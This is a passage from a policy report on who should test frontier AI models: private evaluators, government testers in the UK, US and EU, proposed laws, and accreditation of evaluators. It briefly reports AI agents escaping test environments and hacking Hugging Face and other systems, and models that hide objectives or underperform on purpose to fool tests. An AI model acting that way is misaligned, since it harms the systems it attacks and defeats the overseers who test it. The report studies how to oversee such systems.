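Staffing figures suggest that outside testers have little spare capacity. Apollo is putting six people into OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work, to examine one kind of risk. Doing the same once a year for all six signatories of the White House accord would take 12 person-years annually. That is about half a year's work for all the technical staff METR lists, and it would not cover biological weapons, theft of the weights or compliance.

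Money may also become a tighter limit. METR's team used $400,000 of computing in six days, not counting salaries. Brundage and colleagues allow about that much for a whole AAL-1 audit. The Hugging Face incident was unusually complicated, but developers increasingly run large numbers of agents, and an evaluator without free use of a developer's models may struggle to keep up.

Evaluators can work quickly if the question is narrow. Transluce has six weeks for its first look at OpenAI's alignment tests, and a fuller assessment is planned for early 2027. The accord's signatories have little time before its December deadline to negotiate terms, clear staff and set up secure workspaces, so some may well choose whichever firm is available.

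### Better methods or milder evaluators

Competition between private evaluators could improve the tests. Stein and colleagues hoped it would improve benchmarks and other black-box tests, and there are signs of this elsewhere, as METR, Apollo and Transluce have each developed a different way of examining agents. A developer that wants to find its model's faults before customers do has good reason to pay for the most thorough test.

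A developer that only wants a clean report may choose the most lenient evaluator. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a developer that wants a rigorous test, since both would announce that an independent expert had examined their model. Experience in other industries with auditors who depend on their clients' fees gives some grounds for this concern.

Frontier AI developers so far seem to have used their bargaining power more over access than over fees. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the November agreements fall well short of this. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, can withhold information from it on several grounds, and gave each of the four assessors different terms. The magazine's parent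 organisation is suing OpenAI, but the complaint about access matches Transluce's account of its own terms. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalls watching outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this, given Altman's promise.

An evaluator that insists on better terms risks losing the work to one that doesn't. Evaluators can reduce this risk by agreeing on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard for the conditions under which its members should work, and Transluce will use it to report the conditions it had at OpenAI. A developer could still hire a firm outside the forum, but it would have to explain why it had avoided the best-known testers.

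Reputation gives some protection for now. METR and Apollo would lose most of their value to OpenAI if other researchers stopped believing them, and critics faulted the terms of the November agreements in detail within days. The protection will be weaker if the accord, and later the Illinois law, bring in firms that have no reputation among AI researchers to lose and whose clients mainly need a signature.

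Competition between evaluators is safer for developing tests than for judging models. If several evaluators publish their methods and try them on the same model, other researchers can see which tests found more problems. They can't make that comparison when a firm chosen by the developer gives the only opinion, based on confidential records.

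## Using a government body

A government can assess a model without being chosen or paid by its developer. It can also do several things that firms and charities can't, although none of the three best-known government testers, in the UK, the US and the European Union, can yet do all of them well.

### What only a government can do

Governments can compel access. Private evaluators have to negotiate for what they see, whereas a developer that refuses a legal order faces a penalty.

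Government testers can also use classified knowledge. A private biosecurity group can judge whether a model gives good laboratory advice, but it may not know which steps past state weapons programmes failed at, and therefore which answers are most worrying.

A government tester usually takes no fee from the developer, so it has no client to lose. But if the developer gives it access voluntarily, the developer can also withdraw that access.

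Finally, a government can stop a release or take a model off the market. The US did this in June 2026, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). On 12 June the Department of Commerce used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department cited a security concern but did not say what it was. According to the senators, it later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The department lifted the last controls on 30 June, after 18 days of private talks.

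### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK set up its institute in November 2023. It has no direct regulatory powers, so developers choose whether to send it their models. Its budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the ratio of budgets at about eight to one, apparently because it leaves out a loan to the American centre.

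Funding seems to make a difference. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. The developers wrote those reports and may have left out problems that the American centre found. The UK institute also has close links to British intelligence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency.

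The institute has become more open about its results. It did not name the five models it had tested when it first published results in May 2024, but by September 2026 it was naming the models it tested, as in its report on GPT-6 Astra. That model was already on sale, so the report could warn users but not delay the release. The institute would also be much less useful if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped sending it models, which gives it some reason to be tactful.

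### The US centre

The American centre, part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because an executive order told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

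Like the UK institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) relies on voluntary agreements. It reached the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that they cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

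The centre had about $15 million to spend in 2026, from its regular $10 million and half of a two-year loan. Leadership turnover and limits on publishing have been bigger problems this year than money. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the commerce secretary. In May the commerce department took details of the new agreements off its website, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In a letter, the Office of Sen. Budd (2026), a Republican, urged the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible.

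The halt was partial. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. In a joint assessment published in July, the centre and the UK institute found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The centre still writes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft about measuring how much a model helps people do dangerous things. The centre therefore continues to do useful technical work, but the public now seems to learn little from it about the American models that its agreements cover.

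The centre also had little influence over the June order. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, but the decision came out of a struggle between senior officials and business leaders, and the tests apparently had little effect on it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the White House planned in October to have three of the centre's senior officials answer to two of the president's advisers because of coordination problems with the Department of Commerce.

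### The American framework for cyber tests

CAISSI's own evaluations are unclassified. The administration chose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, for classified tests of hacking ability. The June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) set up this arrangement.

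Under the order, several agencies first develop a secret benchmark of cyber abilities. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", and a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count. If the model will count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and can help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the first outside companies get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so it also allows much shorter access.

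The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a virus might never count as covered, even if the government very much wanted to see it.

The White House had still not released the detailed framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The benchmark has to stay secret, or developers could train on it, but there seems to be less reason to withhold from the public how long a review takes or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result.

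It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is in practice. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. A developer that has just watched a rival lose two products for more than two weeks may not feel free to refuse a request.

In December the NSA and two other agencies published a conclusion without the evidence behind it. American developers had disclosed AI discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies said these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the affected systems. Their statement is more useful than silence, and naming the systems might have helped attackers. But readers have to trust the agencies' conclusion, much as they have to trust a developer's account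 of its own tests.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has the legal powers that the UK and US testers lack. It is part of the European Commission, which makes the formal decisions. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents and access to a model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

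The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. They send in their safety report, and the Commission can act if it is dissatisfied with it.

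The Commission may soon start its first big cases. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

The Commission may not have the power to punish what happened. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. If the lawyers are right, the strongest enforcement powers of the three would not apply to one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

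The office also has limited capacity to run tests. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but their work ranged from drafting guidance to promoting European AI, and many were lawyers or policy specialists. That year it also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | None over developers | None over developers; other agencies can restrict a model | Can demand access and evaluate; the Commission can restrict a model or fine its developer |
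| Staff | More than three times the US centre's | Small, with no permanent head | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, plus a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Agreements | Voluntary, including with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Voluntary, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Access does not depend on agreement; signing the code of practice is voluntary |
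| Published tests | Named models, including GPT-6 Astra | Recently Chinese models | Power to evaluate dates only from August 2026 |
| Disclosure | Publishes findings but holds back sensitive details | Administration halted model reports in June 2026 | Must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

### Proposals for compulsory review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, welcomed the June order but said that a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA any covered model, with information on its training, safety tests and planned use, before first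 releasing it or releasing it again after a substantial change. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could take 30 more.

The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace this review.

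The bill would fill the biggest gap in the June framework by covering biological and chemical weapons. It would do less about models that misbehave before release, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend use of a model, even inside the company that developed it, if the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That bill otherwise relies mainly on private auditors, some of whom the government would license.

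Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants to go much further. Her framework, released in October and not yet a bill, would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and renew it every ten years. Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate in isolated government facilities that their high-risk systems are safe, and get federal approval before releasing them. Officials and certified non-profits could also test systems already in use, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown.

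A new National AI Charter Authority would run the federal testing and oversee compliance. Developers would fund their own tester through charter fees, but they couldn't switch to another one. The framework doesn't define an "AI company", so it is hard to estimate how many systems the facilities would have to test. It also combines testing with breaking up companies and putting union representatives on boards, and someone who supports one part may well oppose the others.

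Neither proposal will become law quickly. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but Trump can veto their bills. Gottheimer will also have to reintroduce his bill if the current Congress ends in January without passing it.

### Objections and replies

Governments struggle to hire people who can test frontier models. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities can't match (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Civil service pay can't match it either, and a US testing body could need hundreds of staff. Congress could pay more, and one House draft would give the American centre $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts above the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But when lawmakers tried in June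 to increase the centre's funding through another bill, a spending rule capped the figure at $20 million. Pay is also not the only problem, since Burns was willing to take the job and the White House removed him.

A more serious objection is that a government tester depends on whoever is in power. AP quotes critics who fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. An administration could also use a test to punish a company it disliked. Supporters of moving the centre closer to the White House reply that this could bring it more influence and money. It might, but outsiders would then find it harder to believe a reassuring result about a company the president favours.

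A better reply is to establish the tester in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House, would do this for the centre, making it harder to abolish. The bill probably would not have kept Burns in the job, because the law would also need to give the director a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal.

Governments also want their own companies to outcompete foreign ones. According to NIST's description, CAISI should guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries and help ensure US dominance of international standards. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. American regulators have had similar conflicts of interest before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, and the FAA had a duty to promote aviation until 1996.

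The other departments that could house the tester have interests of their own too. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. That department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has a use for the abilities it would be testing for. An independent agency would avoid some of these conflicts of interest but would have fewer allies when budgets are tight.

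Government review could also delay releases. If the six developers that signed the White House accord each released four models a year, and each review took 30 days, the NSA would have about two under way at any time, which seems manageable. Reviews of modified models would add to this. Gottheimer's deadline keeps developers from waiting indefinitely, but if an understaffed NSA missed it, a dangerous model could be released. A longer default delay for models that score badly on quick tests would reduce that risk. Thirty days is also far too short for a study like the novice laboratory trial.

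Delay matters most when a company can't find out why it is waiting. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes heavy regulation, argues that an order to stop development could destroy a small company before its appeal ends, because investors and engineers would leave. The five senators, who want a legal framework for testing, made a related complaint about the June order and asked the administration for public criteria, a chance for companies to respond to the evidence, and a way to appeal. A government could provide all of these without shortening its tests.

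Finally, relying on one government body creates a single point of failure. If the NSA wrote a poor benchmark, few people outside the agency could notice, because the benchmark is secret. The best protection is to have somebody else test the same model. The UK institute's findings on GPT-5.6 would have been valuable to the US government even if its own centre had been at full strength. An agency that held several developers' unreleased models would also be an attractive target for spies. Governments can limit this risk by testing models on the developer's premises, although Jayapal's framework would do the opposite.

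### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

Testing a model produces evidence about it, while regulating means deciding what the developer must do in response. Some government bodies do both, such as the US road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets the safety standards. Drug companies run trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration, which then decides whether to approve the drug. The National Transportation Safety Board, which found the flaw in Boeing's simulator test, investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't order anyone to follow them.

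The AI Office combines the two jobs, and Jayapal's authority would too, whereas the UK institute only tests. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would come close to combining them, since its recommendations would usually bind the developer.

The case for combining testing and regulation is that a regulator that can't test has to rely on the company's account, as the FAA did with MCAS. A tester with no regulator behind it may also be unable to act on something alarming it finds.

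But developers are likely to be more guarded with a tester that can fine them. An engineer who would readily show the UK institute a strange result might consult a lawyer before showing it to the Commission. An agency that has approved a model also has a reason to defend its decision when new evidence appears. And a regulator that is being pushed to allow a launch could pressure its own testers, as a developer's managers can.

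On balance, it seems better to have separate bodies for testing and regulation, as long as the law connects them. The regulator should be able to compel access on the testers' behalf, and the testers should have to pass serious findings to the regulator. This would make some engineers more cautious, but less so than if the testers could impose fines.

In June 2026, one US government office tested Anthropic's model and other officials took it off the market. Those officials had no duty to consider the test or explain what it had shown. A law could require whoever signs such an order to state which findings justify it, and to put any dangerous details in a classified annex.

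## Using professional and accreditation bodies to vouch for evaluators

The signatories of the White House accord must hire outside auditors by the end of December, and governments without their own testers will also have to hire outside ones. Few of these buyers can easily tell a good evaluator from a poor one. In older industries, they would look for a credential from a professional or accreditation body. Professional bodies vouch for people, such as surgeons, while accreditation bodies vouch for organisations, such as medical laboratories. These bodies usually don't do any testing themselves, and they would not test AI models.

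Credentials like these are usually voluntary, but a licence is required to do the work. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes such licences for private auditors.

### From application to removal

A professional body usually requires applicants to have a degree or some years of relevant work. Candidates then take exams and agree to a code of conduct. Trainee chartered accountants in England must also complete 450 days of practical work. Members have to keep their knowledge up to date, and some bodies make them renew the credential every few years. If a client complains, the body investigates and can reprimand, fine or expel the member. Expulsion is a serious threat where the law reserves the work for members, as it does for auditing company accounts in the UK, but it would not stop an AI evaluator from testing models.

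A laboratory that applies to UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, lists the tests it wants accredited and submits its procedures. Assessors, including subject specialists, visit the laboratory, review its records and watch staff at work. The laboratory must fix any faults they find before UKAS will accredit it. UKAS normally checks again every year and reassesses the whole laboratory every four years. It also hears complaints, and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation, or remove individual tests from it.

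Accreditation covers a specific list of tests. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in water may be poor at detecting bacteria. Anyone who sees the word "accredited" in a report on an AI model should check which tests the accreditation covers.

### Qualifications for people

Several bodies already offer AI audit or governance qualifications. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced one called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold an audit qualification and sit a 90-question multiple-choice exam. The International Association of Privacy Professionals certifies people in AI governance. ForHumanity, a non-profit, trains auditors to use its own criteria, and practitioners have set up an International Association of Algorithmic Auditors.

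These qualifications may well help a bank that wants someone to review its lending software. But a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a person can get past a frontier model's refusals, or would notice that the model was deliberately underperforming on a test. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says the quality of existing certificates is difficult to judge, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

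*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) reports that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. It proposes a credential based partly on practical tests like those forensic laboratories take. Examiners could hide some test cases in an evaluator's ordinary work to check that it is as careful when it doesn't know it is being tested.

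In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. An examiner could use models like this to test and compare evaluators, as long as all of them got the same access.

A new professional body would also have to decide who sets the exam. Most people qualified to set it belong to the same small circle as developers' staff and the evaluators that developers hire. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites research on the danger of an ideological "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share the same ideas about which risks matter. An exam could entrench those ideas by making them a condition of entry.

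### The British plan

The UK government wants to build a profession around AI assurance, its term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. By its count, 524 UK companies sold some form of AI assurance, and the sector employed about 12,500 people. Its roadmap compared three ways to raise the quality of their work and put certification or a professional register for individuals first.

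Certifying evaluators would let firms show customers that their staff are qualified, and would give newcomers a route into the work. But the government thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession. It wanted a code of ethics and an agreed list of skills first, and suggested that certification could begin with auditing, which is more mature than the rest of the market.

Another option in the roadmap is to certify processes, such as a firm's procedure for checking an AI system for bias. But firms combine these processes differently for each client, and certification can be slow. In a 2021 survey cited in the roadmap, approval under a well-known computer security scheme took six months to a year on average. A certificate might also imply that experts agree on the best procedure when they don't.

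The government postponed accreditation of assurance firms because their services vary widely and there are still few standards to assess them against. It made a partial exception for accredited certification of firms' management systems, which it considered the most feasible form in the near term.

In June 2026 the government set up a consortium to start this work, initially for one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, leads the consortium, and the other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year, including the code of ethics, the skills framework and guidance on the information that assurance firms need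 from their clients. Practitioners will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register.

The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that AI assurance had no agreed skills framework, no clear career path and no professional body to uphold standards. Research for the roadmap found that firms train their own auditors because relevant courses are expensive and often of little practical use.

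The government's order makes sense for a market of several hundred firms with very different clients. It fits frontier AI less well, because only a few organisations test frontier models and they work in teams. The UK accountancy body ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* says that even auditing how a company manages AI takes a mix of skills that no one person naturally has. A test for biological weapons also depends on the evaluator's computers, security and record-keeping, which a certificate for one employee would not cover. None of the consortium's core members is known for testing frontier models, so its framework may suit a bank's AI auditor better than METR's staff.

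### Which standard fits which job

Accreditation bodies assess organisations against international standards, most of which contain nothing specific to AI. Four of these standards could apply to evaluators of frontier AI.

| Standard | Written for | Possible job in frontier AI | What accreditation would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Running a virology benchmark or a hacking test | The evaluator can run the listed tests consistently and report how uncertain the results are | Whether a high score means real danger |
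| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining a data centre or a developer's release records | Inspectors are competent to judge what they see against stated requirements | Whether the requirements are strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | Certifying that one version of a model meets a specification | The certifier follows a set scheme, and the people who examine the product do not make the final decision | What the specification should be, and whether the next version meets it |
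| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Auditing how a developer assigns responsibility and manages risk | Auditors have suitable skills in AI and in auditing | Whether any particular model is safe |

ISO/IEC 17025 is the closest standard for an organisation that tests models. Under it, laboratories have to record enough detail for someone to repeat the test, and compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. Evaluators could make that comparison by separately testing the same model. An evaluator that often adds tests would need a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory add or change methods within agreed limits without a new assessment each time.

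Inspection under ISO/IEC 17020 would suit checks of a developer's security or records, because inspectors can use professional judgement where the requirements are general. Product certification is a poor fit for now. It works for products such as electric kettles, which have a detailed specification and stay the same for years, but nobody has agreed on a specification for a safe frontier model, and developers often change their models after release.

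Accreditation doesn't prove that an evaluator is independent of the developer. Many manufacturers run accredited laboratories that test their own products, and a frontier developer's testing team could in principle apply for accreditation too. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into types. A type A body is independent of the parties involved, while a type B body inspects only for the organisation it belongs to. Readers can check the type to see whether an accredited inspection was independent.

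In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). These certifiers assess organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, as Schellman had done when it certified Anthropic six months earlier.

In September 2025 UKAS had nearly finished assessing the first seven certifiers in its scheme, including Schellman, and 12 more were applying. Its assessors were watching certifiers at work in the UK, the US, China and India. This is real scrutiny of the certifiers, but *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a technical specification for individual systems. UKAS can therefore vouch for Schellman, and Schellman for how Anthropic is run, without either testing Claude.

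### Accountants before and after Enron

NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) treats financial auditing as an obvious model for AI because one body sets the standards and independent, certified professionals apply them. American accountants had such a system by 2001. Their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the auditing standards and a code of ethics. Every three years, each big firm had another firm review its quality controls, and a Public Oversight Board funded by the profession supervised the reviews.

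None of the biggest accounting firms had ever failed a peer review. In January 2002 Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed its latest one, by Deloitte. Andersen's client Enron had gone bankrupt the month before, after hiding billions of dollars of debt, but Deloitte had not looked at the Enron audit. Deloitte also had little reason to be harsh, because a firm that failed a rival could expect the rival to fail it in return.

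The oversight board could not make up for this. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted the board to check whether firms were following the independence rules, but the profession refused to pay for the work. The Institute was also slow to discipline its members because it usually put cases on hold until any lawsuits were over.

Congress replaced much of this system in July 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board. The board's own staff inspect the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and they choose which audits to review. The board also writes the auditing standards, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. It is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules.

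Inspection seems to have helped. Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. In a 2016 study, he found that auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls.

The board has not made audits reliable, though. In 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, its inspectors found that the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. KPMG also hired former board employees and obtained through them confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

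Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI that would accredit evaluators, inspect their work and could revoke their accreditation. It could also have a second evaluator repeat an audit with the same access, to see whether it reached the same conclusion. To keep the body from serving one government or the industry, they suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and giving many of the seats to people from outside both AI and auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) also uses the PCAOB's record to support an oversight board that could set independence rules and discipline auditors.

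Inspectors would be hard to find. A new board that hired even five of METR's technical staff would weaken one of the main organisations it was meant to inspect. Having evaluators review one another would be cheaper, but there are far fewer frontier evaluators than there were accounting firms, and many of them know each other, so their reviews could easily be even more lenient than Deloitte's review of Andersen. A small board that redid one or two audits a year would probably achieve more, provided that developers had to give the second team access.

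### The PIP breast implants

About 300,000 women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). EU law required PIP to have an officially approved certifier assess its design and quality system, and it used TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. From about 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in the approved design.

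TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and prepared false records. The certifier never checked the company's business records or had the implants tested. French regulators discovered the fraud at an inspection in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The German courts rejected the patient's claim. In a separate case in 2021, an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

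An accreditation assessor would have struggled to prevent this. An assessor who joined one of the visits would probably have seen trained staff following the agreed procedure, but the procedure itself did little to catch a company that was lying. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers visit without warning, test samples and compare the amount of raw material a company had bought with the number of products it had made.

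A dishonest AI developer could deceive an evaluator much as PIP deceived its certifier, by supplying a safer version of a model than the one customers use or by leaving a training run out of its records. To check for a substituted model, the evaluator could open an ordinary customer account and compare the answers it gets there with those from the model it was given. To look for hidden training runs, it could compare the developer's computing bills with its list of runs, as a certifier might compare purchases of gel with sales of implants. An accreditation body could refuse to accredit any evaluator whose procedures lacked such checks.

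### Accrediting evaluators before the science has settled

Even an honest and careful evaluator may be using a test that doesn't work. *Key Institutional Considerations* distinguishes an evaluator's skill in applying a method from evidence that the method can support the claims made with it. For decades, for example, American courts heard evidence from dentists who matched bite marks to suspects' teeth. Many of these dentists were certified by a specialist board, but in 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the president found that bite-mark analysis fell far short of scientific standards.

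ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate methods they develop themselves. A laboratory that measures lead can test its method on a sample whose lead content others have already established. AI evaluators can sometimes make an equivalent, as Anthropic did by deliberately training a model to have a hidden objective. But no one has a model known to enable a novice to make a biological weapon, and no one should try to create one for calibration. An evaluator can compare its benchmark with a study like Active Site's novice trial, but the trial's result was itself uncertain.

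NIST, the US standards institute, says in its *Outline proposed zero draft standard AI testing evaluation verification and validation* that the rapid pace of change is a reason not to prescribe specific methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has more practical guidance for outside evaluators, but it covers only existing tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out most of what a frontier evaluator needs to get right: adversarial testing, tests of how agents behave, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results.

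An accreditation body that picked methods now could mislead buyers and hold back better tests. But accreditation need not start with methods. An assessor can already check whether an evaluator:

- writes down its questions and its criteria for success before it starts, and records later changes;
- keeps the evidence behind each finding, so that another team could check it;
- discloses its financial ties and keeps staff with a stake in the developer off the job;
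- protects model weights and dangerous results from theft;
- says so when no validated method exists for the question it was asked.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body review an evaluator's internal governance and ask it to prove that it follows certain standards. *Key Institutional Considerations* would add duties as methods mature. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic credential in AI, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. An accreditation body could withhold an endorsement until someone had shown that the tests in that field work.

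An assessor could, for example, check METR's published account of the limits on its Hugging Face investigation against the contract and the team's files. But the team had an AI model read most of the evidence, and there is no accepted error rate for that method. The assessor could confirm that the team had disclosed this problem, but not that its findings were right.

Accrediting conduct first favours organisations that are good at paperwork. A large accounting firm could probably satisfy the whole list within months without employing anyone who can test a frontier model, while a small specialist with much better tests might struggle to document its procedures. Buyers could then mistake the firm's accreditation for proof that it understands AI. The accreditation body should therefore state on the certificate that it covers only conduct, and name any tests the body has also assessed.

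The accreditation body could also let unaccredited specialists work under an accredited lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for individuals, partly to bring in academics who have the technical skills but no audit experience.

It would be sensible to start accrediting tests themselves with automated benchmarks, because evaluators already have government guidance for them and can easily repeat each other's work. Accreditation for laboratory studies of novices, or for investigations of what AI agents did inside a company, will probably take years longer. Until then, buyers will have to judge evaluators who do this work by their past reports and by asking other specialists to read them.

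## Setting the independence rules: who chooses the evaluator and who pays

A credential can show that an evaluator is competent, but not that it will give a paying client bad news. In 2009, private pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, held certificates from the state regulator, yet many were inventing their readings. Economists then ran an experiment there to see what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its own auditor.

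### The Gujarat experiment

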